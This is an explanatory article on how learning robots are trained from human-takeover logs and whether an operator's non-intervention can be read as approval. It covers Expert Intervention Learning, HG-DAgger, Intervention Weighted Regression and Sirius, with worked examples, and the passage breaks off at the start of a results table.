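# Reading non-intervention as approval in robot learning

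## How operators supervise learning robots, and what non-intervention could mean

Many robots learn partly while they work. A human operator watches the robot, takes control when something goes wrong, and hands control back afterward. Engineers then retrain the robot on the recording. Most of the recording usually shows the robot working alone while the operator could have taken over but did not. Each such stretch is a non-intervention. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, a robot should learn from it.

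Suppose a robot arm spends ten minutes fitting gears onto shafts. At 2:10 it jams a gear against the side of a shaft, and the operator takes over for 20 seconds to free it. At 5:42 the gripper closes beside a gear instead of around it, and the operator takes over for another 12 seconds. At 8:25 the arm knocks a seated gear loose, and the operator spends 28 seconds putting it back. This log is invented, but *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a real arm inserting gears under this kind of supervision. In the invented log, the operator controlled the arm for one minute in total. The arm may have worked well for the other nine, or it may have scraped a gear across the board at 4:00 while the operator was looking at a phone. In both cases, the log would show that the robot was in control at 4:00 and that the operator did not take over.

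### Policies, demonstrations and compounding errors

A state is the robot's situation at one instant, including its joint angles and the positions of the gears. An action is the command the robot carries out next. The policy is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint readings. Observation and state can differ (the gripper may hide a gear from the camera), but in much of the mathematics they are treated as the same, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$.

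Many methods also learn an action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, which is a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and error on numerical rewards, $Q$ is the total reward expected after that action, so higher is better. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) instead uses $Q$ as a cost, so its policy picks the action with the lowest $Q$.

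The simplest way to train a policy is from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. Behavior cloning trains the policy to give high probability to the action the person took in each recorded state. It provides no examples of what to do in states the person never visited, and a policy that makes small errors will reach such states.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how errors compound when a robot imitates an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states in the expert's demonstrations, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If an error at step $t$ takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, it may keep erring for the remaining $T-t$ steps. Summing $\epsilon(T-t)$ over the whole task gives roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$, so the expected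 number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length. The paper states the bound as $T^2\epsilon$. For a 300-step attempt and one error in 10,000 steps, that bound is nine errors. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected number would be 0.03.

Imitation may be harder for robot arms, because their actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a short list. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some control problems the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system itself damps out disturbances. They also found that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations, and that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of states limit the error. Neither finding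 removes the basic difficulty that a recording of flawless work contains few examples of recovering from mistakes.

### Who decides when control changes hands

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, the expert gives the right action for every state the robot visited, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the expert could recover quickly from any single error, the guaranteed upper limit on mistakes grows only in proportion to $T$.

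With a human expert this is awkward. Someone who must supply steering commands that the car does not obey loses the feedback that good steering depends on, which is why Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the operator take the wheel outright and keep it until ready to give it back. This is human-gated supervision: the operator alone decides when control changes hands. Liu and colleagues write the behavior of the human-robot team as

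$$\pi(a \mid s) = I(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + (1 - I(s))\,\pi_R(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the operator's way of acting, $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy, and $I(s)$ is 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise. The formula makes the takeover depend on the robot's state and nothing else. A real operator's decision also depends on the operator, who may be tired, or patient, or looking the wrong way, and most of the disagreement about non-intervention starts from that omission.

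The alternative is robot-gated supervision, in which software determines when to call for help. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares each short burst of motion that the policy proposes with a memory of successful runs, and passes control to the operator after repeated mismatches. A period without intervention then reflects the software's threshold, not a human judgment about the robot's behavior, so it can hardly be read as approval.

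### The parts of a takeover log

Liu and colleagues' operator took about 2 seconds on average to react to a mistake, a time in which their robot carried out roughly 15 actions. At that rate the ten-minute gear log has 4,500 steps. With 15 steps set aside on either side of each human correction, it divides like this:

| Part of the log | Steps in the gear example | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous steps | 3,960 | The policy, with the operator watching (or not) |
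| Pre-takeover window | 45 | The policy, just before each takeover |
| Human correction | 450 | The operator |
| Resumed autonomy | 45 | The policy, just after control returns |

The pre-takeover window exists because people react late. By the time the operator grabs the controls at 2:10, the gear has already been scraping for a second or two, and those last robot actions presumably provoked the takeover. Liu and colleagues therefore give them zero weight in training. But the window's length is a guess about human reaction time, and a window that is too long or too short mislabels data. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, encountered this problem in simulated driving with operators who often intervened late. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps for an existing method. Labeling all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did labeling everything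 outside the chosen window as good. They attribute this to long windows mixing harmless actions with harmful ones, and to unsafe actions in runs where nobody intervenes.

Even the human corrections in the log, where a competent person is in control, have limits as training data. A correction begins in a state that the operator would not have chosen, so it shows how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) asks the operator to describe the reason for the takeover in words, because the motion alone does not show which feature of the scene prompted it. The first seconds of a correction can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots with dexterous hands, separates out an "adaptation" stage in which even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back while they adjust to the robot's posture. On both of its tasks, putting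 bread in a toaster and erasing a whiteboard, a policy trained to imitate the interventions directly did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly.

Resumed autonomy gets less attention. Bahety and colleagues record a fixed number of policy steps after the operator lets go as a separate window. These steps arguably should be treated differently from the rest of the autonomous operation, because the operator hands back control on purpose. When the operator did so at 2:30 in the gear log, they were certainly looking at the arm and had just judged it fit to continue. At 4:00 there was no comparable action to indicate that the operator was watching or approved.

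### Four conditions for reading non-intervention as acceptance

A period without intervention shows that the robot behaved acceptably only if the operator would have taken over if a fault had occurred. That requires four things of the operator.

Non-intervention can indicate approval only if the operator was paying attention. Human-gated systems assume continuous monitoring, and Liu and colleagues list the burden of this monitoring among their system's limitations. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the operator did not react in time on several occasions, though no one had told them to be slow.

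Reading non-intervention as approval assumes that the operator could perceive the fault. Some errors are too small to notice until they add up, as when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. Others never become visible; for example, a gear pressed onto its shaft with too much force can look the same on a video feed as one pressed on correctly. The operator also sees the robot's motion but not the rule behind it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a persistent gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned.

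**The operator judged the fault worth a takeover.** Taking over takes effort and interrupts the work, so operators tolerate some bad behavior. Zhu and colleagues saw operators notice a developing mistake and wait to see whether the policy would recover. The researchers expect this to happen more as policies improve and operators come to trust them. This makes the intervention rate, a common measure of progress, harder to interpret. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding system whose operators step in when the robot becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal, uses that rate as a practical sign of whether the policy needs more teaching. A falling rate could mean that the policy has improved or that operators have become more lenient.

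Reading non-intervention as approval assumes that the operator had time to act. If a fault begins and ends within the 2-second reaction time, even an alert operator will not take over. In a few of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the operator took control but the car still crashed. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that their method does not suit domains where a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

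A takeover is better evidence of the operator's attention and judgment than a non-intervention is. An operator who takes control because of a fault must have been watching, seen the fault and minded it, even if the reaction came late. When the operator does not intervene, any of these conditions may be missing.

The four conditions combine into a detection probability, the chance that a faulty stretch leads to a takeover. Suppose each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold. Then the detection probability is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, and roughly a third of faulty stretches pass without a takeover. Suppose further that one stretch in ten contains a fault and that the operator never interrupts a good one. Among the quiet stretches, the share with a fault is then

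$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.34}{0.1 \times 0.34 + 0.9} \approx 3.7\%,$$

down from 10% before anyone looked at the log. So non-intervention counts for something here, and quite a lot. With an operator who catches one fault in five, the share drops only to 8.2%. For a kind of fault that the operator cannot see at all it does not drop, and a thousand quiet hours would leave the estimate where it began. (All these inputs are made up. An ordinary takeover log does not contain the real ones.)

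Even when all four conditions are met, non-intervention implies only that the robot did nothing this operator, on this occasion, thought bad enough to stop. The robot could still have been slow or clumsy, and another operator might have had a different threshold for intervening. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task and say that their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

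### Five readings of the same nine minutes

Methods differ in how far they treat non-intervention as approval. Spencer and colleagues treat it as a sign that the robot's behavior is good enough, so the policy learns to stay among the states and actions that the operator let pass. Liu and colleagues also train the policy to copy the robot's own uncorrected actions, with less weight than the human corrections. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) score a takeover −1 and everything else 0, so a step without intervention only avoids a penalty. Zhu and colleagues interpret the log using a model of the operator, in which a period without intervention is weaker evidence under a distracted or tolerant operator than under a strict one. Kelly and colleagues don't use non-intervention as evidence and train on what the human did. Amin, Aniceto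 and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, do learn from the autonomous periods but judge them by the outcome of the attempt.

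## Non-intervention as a mark of good-enough behavior

To act optimally everywhere, a robot needs its operator's advice everywhere, but it can manage with much less if it only has to keep the operator from taking over. It then needs to know where acceptable behavior ends, which it can roughly infer from when the operator takes over and when they don't. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which the same group later extended with fuller proofs and another experiment.

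Spencer and colleagues had in mind tasks like driving and manipulation, where several approaches are acceptable and the person watching doesn't much care which one the robot picks. For example, a car may pass a parked van with one meter to spare or two, and a complete value function would rank the two passes. EIL tries to learn only a level set, the boundary where a score crosses a fixed threshold, and which side of it each action falls on.

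### The region the operator leaves alone

EIL assumes that the operator regards some set of state-action pairs, $G$, as good enough. While the robot stays inside this good-enough region, the operator leaves it alone, even when the operator would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves $G$, the operator takes over and steers it back in.

There is no reward signal in this setting, so the robot's objective comes entirely from the operator's behavior:

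$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{(s,\pi(s))\notin G\}\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{I}_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi_H(s)\}\big].$$

The left-hand term is the share of time the robot spends outside $G$, averaged over $d_\pi$, the states that the robot itself reaches. The right-hand term is the share of correction states in which the policy would pick a different action from the operator's. Those states have their own distribution, $d^{I}_\pi$, because the operator only visits them after the robot has gone wrong. The constant $\lambda$ weights copying the corrections against staying in $G$. EIL keeps the two kinds of state separate by treating a takeover as the end of the robot's run.

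The policy takes whichever action has the lowest score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, a cost with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In reinforcement learning, the score an action-value function gives an action normally has to equal the immediate reward plus the expected score of what comes next. EIL drops this requirement, so the score at one step is not tied to the score at the next. Foresight instead comes partly from labeling the steps before a takeover as bad and, in the car experiments, partly from actions that each describe several steps of future motion.

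### Three data sets and their constraints

EIL sorts the steps of each run into three sets. The robot's last steps before a takeover go into the bad set $D_-$, and its earlier steps go into the good-enough set $D_+$. All of the operator's steps go into the correction set $D_C$. A run without a takeover goes entirely into $D_+$. The engineer can also put the first part of a correction into $D_-$, because the operator's action there may be worth copying even though the state is still a bad one to be in.

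Each set then restricts the score, using a threshold $B$:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)\le B \;\text{ on } D_+, \qquad Q_\theta(s,a)>B \;\text{ on } D_-, \qquad Q_\theta(s,a)<Q_\theta(s,a') \;\text{ for all } a'\neq a \text{ on } D_C.$$

These constraints require an operator's action to score lower than every alternative in the same state, so that the policy will choose it. A robot action that went uninterrupted only has to score at or below the threshold. EIL does not require the policy to repeat that action, and an untried alternative may score even lower. If so, the policy will try the alternative on the next run, and the operator can intervene. The method therefore needs repeated rounds of data, and running it once on an old log does not give the same assurance.

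The value of $B$ has no meaning of its own. If the score includes a constant term, changing that term shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect which action has the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues set $B=0$.

Counting violated constraints gives an objective that is hard to minimize, because the count jumps as $\theta$ changes. EIL replaces the counts with hinge losses, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation:

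$$\ell_+ = \max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-B), \qquad \ell_- = \max(0,\,B-Q_\theta(s,a)),$$
$$\ell_C = \sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\big).$$

Spencer and colleagues combine $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ into a bounds loss, $\ell_B$. They describe it as implicit feedback because it depends only on when the operator took over. The correction loss $\ell_C$ is explicit feedback because it uses the actions the operator then took. Training minimizes $\ell_B+\lambda\,\ell_C$.

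This example uses three steps from the gear log, with invented scores and $B=0$. At 1:30 the arm is carrying a gear and nobody intervenes. At 2:09, one second before the takeover, the gear is scraping the shaft. At 2:15 the operator lifts the gear; the other available actions were pushing it and twisting it.

| Time | Set | Constraint | Current score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 | Good enough | $Q\le 0$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
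| 2:09 | Bad | $Q>0$ | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2:15 | Correction | Lifting is cheapest | Lift 0.2, push −0.3, twist 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the score for lifting is 0.5 higher than the score for pushing, which adds 0.5 to the loss. It is already lower than the score for twisting, so that comparison adds nothing. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss is 1.6. If training moves the score at 1:30 to −0.1, the score at 2:09 to 0.2 and the score for lifting to −0.4, the loss becomes zero and learning from these steps stops. Lowering the score at 1:30 to −10 would gain nothing, which is what "good enough" means mathematically.

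These losses include no margin, so a score of zero for every action in every state gives a total loss of zero without separating good-enough steps from bad ones. The usual remedy is to require some distance from the threshold, for example $Q\le B-1$ on good-enough steps and $Q\ge B+1$ on bad ones. A hinge loss with that margin is never smaller than the number of steps on the wrong side of the threshold, so a small loss means few errors. Anyone who implements EIL from the published equations would have to add the margin.

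### The training loop and what it guarantees

EIL starts with an arbitrary policy and three empty data sets. In each round, the robot runs its current policy under supervision, the software sorts the new steps into the three sets, and training finds new parameters that minimize the loss over all the data collected so far. After $N$ rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

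As in DAgger, every change in $\theta$ also changes the states the robot visits, and so the data. Spencer and colleagues handle this by treating training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to $\theta_i$, runs it, and only then finds out the loss function $\ell_i$, which is the average loss on the states that $\theta_i$ reached. Regret is the gap between how the learner did and how the best fixed choice would have done:

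$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta_i)-\varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta).$$

A procedure is no-regret if $\gamma_N$ approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all past data is no-regret when the losses are strongly convex (curved upward everywhere), and its regret then falls roughly as $1/N$. Hinge losses on a linear score are convex but have straight stretches, so they need an added penalty on large parameters to be strongly convex.

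The guarantee then takes one line. The best of the $N$ policies cannot be worse than their average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\theta_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\theta_i)\;=\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

If 20 rounds have an average loss of 0.12 and the best fixed parameters would have averaged 0.05, the regret is 0.07, and at least one of the 20 policies has a loss of 0.12 or less. This is useful because $\ell_i(\theta_i)$ measures each policy on the states it reaches when it drives itself, and behavior cloning offers no comparable assurance.

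The argument works for any loss of this form, including the bounds loss alone, so a robot can learn to stay in the good-enough region from yes-or-no feedback, such as an emergency stop that the operator presses without ever demonstrating anything. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses similar feedback, in which a person stops runs that look unsafe and every other run counts as safe. Spencer and colleagues call the resulting policy near-optimal, by which they mean near-optimal for the bounds loss. Whether staying in the region also completes the task depends on how much the takeovers reveal about the task, and Pronovost and colleagues object that methods of this type leave unstated the assumption that takeovers reveal enough.

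### Why copying corrections may not keep the robot out of trouble

HG-DAgger, which trains on the operator's actions and discards the robot's, amounts to EIL without the bounds loss. Spencer and colleagues' analysis also covers HG-DAgger and guarantees that the policy will be nearly as good as possible at imitating recoveries, though the policy may still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

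Their counterexample has two states in which the robot can choose. From the start, going right is fine and going left leads to a state where the operator always takes over. In that second state the operator demonstrates going left. Count one unit of loss for each bad state or wrongly copied action:

| Choice at the start | Choice in the second state | Bounds loss | Correction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
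| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The first policy in the table triggers a takeover on every run and copies the correction perfectly. If only corrections are scored, it ties with the two policies that never trigger a takeover. The bounds loss distinguishes it from them because it counts the initial left turn as part of what led to the takeover.

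The example proves that corrections are not sufficient in principle, but it is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. In the example, the robot has no information about what the operator would do at the start. A single ordinary demonstration would supply it, and every method in Spencer and colleagues' own car experiments began with one full example run. Corrections can also begin early enough to show the operator avoiding the bad state, not just escaping from it. The argument is strongest when demonstrations are scarce and the operator takes over late.

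### What the guarantee assumes about the labels

Spencer and colleagues use the same symbol for the region that the operator considers good enough and the set of steps that the software labels good enough. The theorem concerns only the second. It compares the learner with the best parameters for the labels in the data and does not establish whether those labels match the operator's opinion. That match is an assumption of the interaction model, in which the operator takes over the moment the robot leaves $G$. EIL thus assumes a detection probability of 1, apart from a short delay that the pre-takeover window is meant to absorb.

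Missed faults put bad steps into the good-enough set. Suppose the robot makes the same mistake 100 times and a share $m$ of those occasions pass without a takeover. With a margin of 1 and a score that can fit this one state-action pair freely, the average loss for scores between $B-1$ and $B+1$ is

$$m\,(1+Q-B)+(1-m)\,(1-Q+B)=1+(2m-1)(Q-B).$$

Training pushes the mistake to the bad side if $m$ is below one half, because the loss then falls as $Q$ rises, and to the good side if $m$ is above one half. An operator who catches 66 of the 100 mistakes therefore teaches the robot that the mistake is bad, despite 34 wrong labels. An operator who catches 20 teaches it that the mistake is acceptable, and collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not help.

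The bound reveals this only sometimes. When labels contradict one another, no parameters can fit them all, so $\varepsilon_N$ stays high and an engineer can see it. But if the operator misses the same fault every time, the labels are consistent, and both $\varepsilon_N$ and $\gamma_N$ can approach zero while the robot keeps making the mistake.

### The one-tenth-scale car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale racing car that follows a rough path around a rectangular track. The path has sharp turns and may run through obstacles, so the car has to depart from it sensibly. At each step, the controller compares 64 motion primitives and carries out only the first command of the one that scores best. Each primitive is a ready-made sequence of steering and acceleration commands that is 15 steps long and covers about 3 meters.

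The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of four features of the predicted motion: whether the car crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how far it stays from the nearest obstacle and how far it strays from the path. EIL therefore had only five numbers to learn. Spencer and colleagues report that the car learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about a minute of operator control. EIL did learn the weights from scratch, but the designers had already chosen the features. A neural network working from camera images would have to find such features in the data, so the small sample counts here are a poor guide to how well it would do.

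They labeled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They based this number on the planning horizon rather than the operator's reaction time, reasoning that the car has typically spent 15 steps planning its way into a bad state before reaching it. They labeled none of the operator's own steps as bad and weighted the two losses equally. They write that a poorly chosen window length degrades EIL's performance gradually toward that of HG-DAgger. But in Zhu and colleagues' simulated highway, where takeovers came late and irregularly, EIL did much worse than HG-DAgger.

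In simulation, a hand-tuned score function stood in for the human operator, taking over whenever the car's action scored worse than a threshold. Spencer and colleagues measured how much worse the learner's choices were than this operator's on a fixed set of states. EIL did better than behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger in a straight hallway and in a right turn, whether they counted only the operator's samples or all samples. This was the best case for EIL, though, because the simulated operator followed the interaction model exactly and used the same features and the same kind of weighted sum as the learner. Some setting of the learner's five weights could therefore reproduce the operator's judgments.

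The comparison with the physical car and a human operator covered the right turn. The researchers asked the operator to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. Each method ran for 24 iterations of up to 70 steps. The sample counts are the amount of data each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and the last two columns describe the policy at the end of training.

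| | Operator samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driving | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL's final policy was 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's and close to the human's in smoothness. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the training data. HG-DAgger trained mostly on recoveries, which are swerves, and its car weaved. EIL also trained on the smooth stretches where the operator did not intervene, and it used the swerves toward the wall just before each takeover as examples of what to avoid. Curvature was one of only four features, so the contrast between the smooth stretches and these swerves presumably raised the penalty on curvature quite directly.

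HG-DAgger, however, reached collision-free driving on the real car with 28% fewer operator samples than EIL and half as many samples overall (8 iterations against 16). Spencer and colleagues write that the physical experiments corroborate their finding from simulation, where EIL needed the least data, but on the measure they chose for the real car, EIL needed more. It may well be that HG-DAgger reached a worse policy sooner, and that a fair comparison would count the samples each method needs to become both safe and smooth, but they don't report that number.

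Smoothness is also an incomplete measure of quality. Behavior cloning had the smoothest final policy but never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger kept a little farther from obstacles than EIL did, but neither came near the human's clearance. The results also give only one value for each method, with no estimate of how much it would vary across repeated training runs. The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from the same numbers. The 2022 version reports a clear performance boost from implicit feedback, while the original paper by Spencer and colleagues concluded only that learning from recoveries alone "can harm performance", which is closer to what the table supports.

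### Strict, lax and inconsistent operators

Spencer and colleagues varied the cost threshold at which the simulated operator took over and compared the results after 200 steps of training. They tried five thresholds, from −1, at which the operator interfered constantly, to 1, at which it hardly interfered. Learning went best at thresholds between these extremes.

An overly strict operator seldom lets the robot get into the varied situations it would learn from. At the extreme, the good-enough region shrinks to nothing, the operator drives all the time, and EIL turns into behavior cloning. An overly lax operator provides few corrections and lets nearly everything the robot does count as good enough. So non-intervention is most useful to EIL when the robot is at real risk of being interrupted. In practice, though, nobody can set a person's threshold as they would a simulated one, and the best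 value presumably changes as the robot improves.

The threshold in that test stayed fixed during training. To test an inconsistent operator, Spencer and colleagues used CarRacing, a video game in which a car follows a track seen from above. They simplified it to three steering choices at a constant low acceleration. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning served as the operator, and its own scores determined when it took over. The network often gave very different scores to views that looked alike, so the labels marked some bad states as good enough and some good states as bad.

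EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, and then both stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues attribute the plateau to the inconsistent scores and take it as a sign of how a novice might affect the system. But HG-DAgger makes no use of non-intervention, so mislabeled stretches without intervention cannot be the whole explanation. Erratic takeovers also determine which states the corrections come from, which affects both methods. The experiment shows that EIL needs a consistent operator, but it doesn't separate the damage done by false approval from that done by badly placed corrections.

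### Whether people keep to a fixed region

Ordinary drivers appear to intervene inconsistently, which matters for EIL. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied a system that controls a car's speed using map data. They borrowed EIL's account of good and bad states but decided against this family of learning methods, because earlier work had found that drivers reliably intervene in some curves but not in comparable ones. EIL would apply each label to all situations with similar features, so a driver's inaction in one curve would lower the cost EIL assigns to the same speed in a curve where the driver always brakes.

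Their alternative adjusts the speed only where a driver intervened. The software extends each pedal intervention backward by up to three seconds of driving, to cover the stretch that prompted it, and then averages the driver's speed with the system's. In a simulator test with 43 drivers, the share of driving time under some kind of intervention fell from about 55% to 23%, and mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the non-adaptive version first, so practice may explain some of the change. The method still leaves the speed unchanged wherever the driver did nothing, but it doesn't use that inaction to infer anything about other stretches of road.

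Evidence from robot arms bears more directly on the good-enough region. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm on three tasks, which produced about 200,000 steps. The researchers then trained a reference value function for each task to compare the moments when people took over with those when they didn't. People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground over a number of steps. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best available action, was almost the same whether or not people took over.

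If that is how operators decide, no fixed set of state-action pairs can describe what they tolerate. For example, the gear arm might press a gear slightly off-center, back away and try again. The operator may let four attempts pass and take over on the fifth, although the fifth is identical to the first. EIL would label the same action good enough four times and bad once. Including the recent past in the state would remove the contradiction but enlarge the space to learn. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) keep EIL's premise that both takeovers and their absence are informative, but learn through an explicit model of how interventions come about.

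The finding about progress calls for some caution. Participants took over when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers briefed them in those words, the result partly reflects the instructions. Progress was also a weak predictor in absolute terms. On held-out test data, a rule based on progress caught 61% of intervention steps, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, catching 45% of intervention steps with 11% of its alarms correct.

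Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked the corrections, which EIL requires to score better than every alternative. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. By this measure, EIL's constraint would be wrong for at least three in ten corrections, and probably more, because it requires the human's action to be better than every alternative, not just the robot's. The reference value function may exaggerate the problem, because it can give a low value to a correction that leads toward a different but workable grasp.

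## Copying the robot's own actions when nobody took over

EIL treats an uninterrupted action as allowed. Behavior cloning goes further and treats it as an example to imitate, so training makes the policy more likely to choose it again. Suppose the gear arm swings wide on its way to a shaft and the operator does not intervene. A shorter path may still score better under EIL, but behavior cloning raises the probability of the wide swing and so lowers that of the shorter path, since the probabilities in any state sum to one.

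### Intervention Weighted Regression

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simple version called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). Operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. The tasks contained bottlenecks, such as the pod holder of a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of motions works. The researchers reasoned that operators tend to take over near a bottleneck and hand back control after it, so the corrections show where the hard parts are and how to get past them.

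IWR sorts the data into two sets, the human corrections $D_I$ and everything else $D_R$, and draws equal-sized batches from each:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_I}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_R}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2.$$

This amounts to counting each correction step $\alpha=|D_R|/|D_I|$ times. IWR keeps the steps just before a takeover in $D_R$, so the policy learns to copy them too.

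Mandlekar and colleagues kept the robot's steps because they worried about forgetting. HG-DAgger discards those steps, so retraining holds the policy in place only where a person has acted. Elsewhere the policy may drift, reach new states and make mistakes that no correction covers. With the robot's steps in the data, the policy stays close to its previous version and keeps arriving at the bottlenecks for which it has corrections. The researchers express this as one objective that the operator and the learner improve in turn:

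$$J(\theta,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[\log R(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}\big).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of recorded runs $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ is a run's total reward, and the KL term measures how far the recorded runs depart from those the policy would produce alone. The operator raises $J$ by intervening where doing so makes runs succeed. Training then raises it by fitting the policy to the recorded runs, which is behavior cloning. The KL term favors keeping the policy's own actions. The researchers chose the even split between the two sets because it worked well across their data, not because it follows from the objective.

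On this argument, the robot's steps belong in the data because they are typical of the policy, whether or not the operator approved of them.

### Sirius and its four classes

Sirius, the system behind Liu and colleagues' gear experiments, relies more heavily on the operator's judgment. Its designers assumed that a robot left to itself is usually behaving reasonably, and that the steps just before a takeover are the exception. They therefore divided the data into demonstrations, human corrections, ordinary robot steps and the pre-takeover window. If class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and the engineer wants it to have a share $P^*(c)$, every step in that class gets the weight

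$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

and training maximizes the average of $w(c)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Liu and colleagues set $P^*$ to one half for corrections and to zero for the pre-takeover window. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot steps get whatever is left.

To see the effect, add 1,500 steps of demonstrations to the gear log, for 6,000 steps in all. The last three columns give the effective makeup of a batch of 400 steps. (Sirius actually draws its batches in the natural proportions and multiplies each step's loss by its weight, which comes to the same thing on average.)

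| Class | Steps in the data | Plain behavior cloning | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,500 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Ordinary robot steps | 4,005 | 267 | 144 | 100 |
| Pre-takeover window | 45 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Human corrections | 450 | 30 | 200 | 200 |

The ordinary robot steps include the 45 just after control returns, which Sirius doesn't separate out. Ordinary robot steps fall from two thirds of the batch to one quarter. Each correction step now counts 6.67 times and each ordinary robot step 0.37 times, so one second of correction counts as much as almost 18 seconds of ordinary robot operation. The ratio grows as the policy improves, because corrections become rarer. If corrections made up 1% of the data, each correction step would count 50 times, and the policy might overfit to a few seconds of human motion.

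Weighting corrections this heavily also assumes that they are good. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that interventions were less efficient than demonstrations for all eight operators, relative to the length of an optimal run. They recommend using corrections only as soft guidance.

After three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four of its tasks, two simulated and two real. Liu and colleagues put its advantage over earlier methods at 8% in simulation and 27% on hardware, though on hardware they evaluated only one training run per method, over 32 trials. (Korkmaz and Bıyık, whose model of the operator matched or beat both IWR and Sirius in simulation, describe their weights as heuristics.)

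### Do the robot's own steps help?

Unchallenged actions can be worth imitating even when they aren't excellent. Collecting them takes no extra human effort if someone is already supervising, and they come from states the policy actually visits, which demonstrations may miss. Imitating them also helps the policy keep the skills it already has. If the gear arm grasps reliably and fails only at insertion, nearly all the corrections will concern insertion, and a policy trained mostly on those will see few examples of grasping and could get worse at it.

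Experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues support this, though the margin was not wide. On a task where the arm threads a rod through a ring, they trained three methods on each other's final data sets, so that differences in the collected data could not explain the results. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data and weighting | On HG-DAgger's data | On unbalanced IWR's data | On IWR's data |
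|---|---|---|---|
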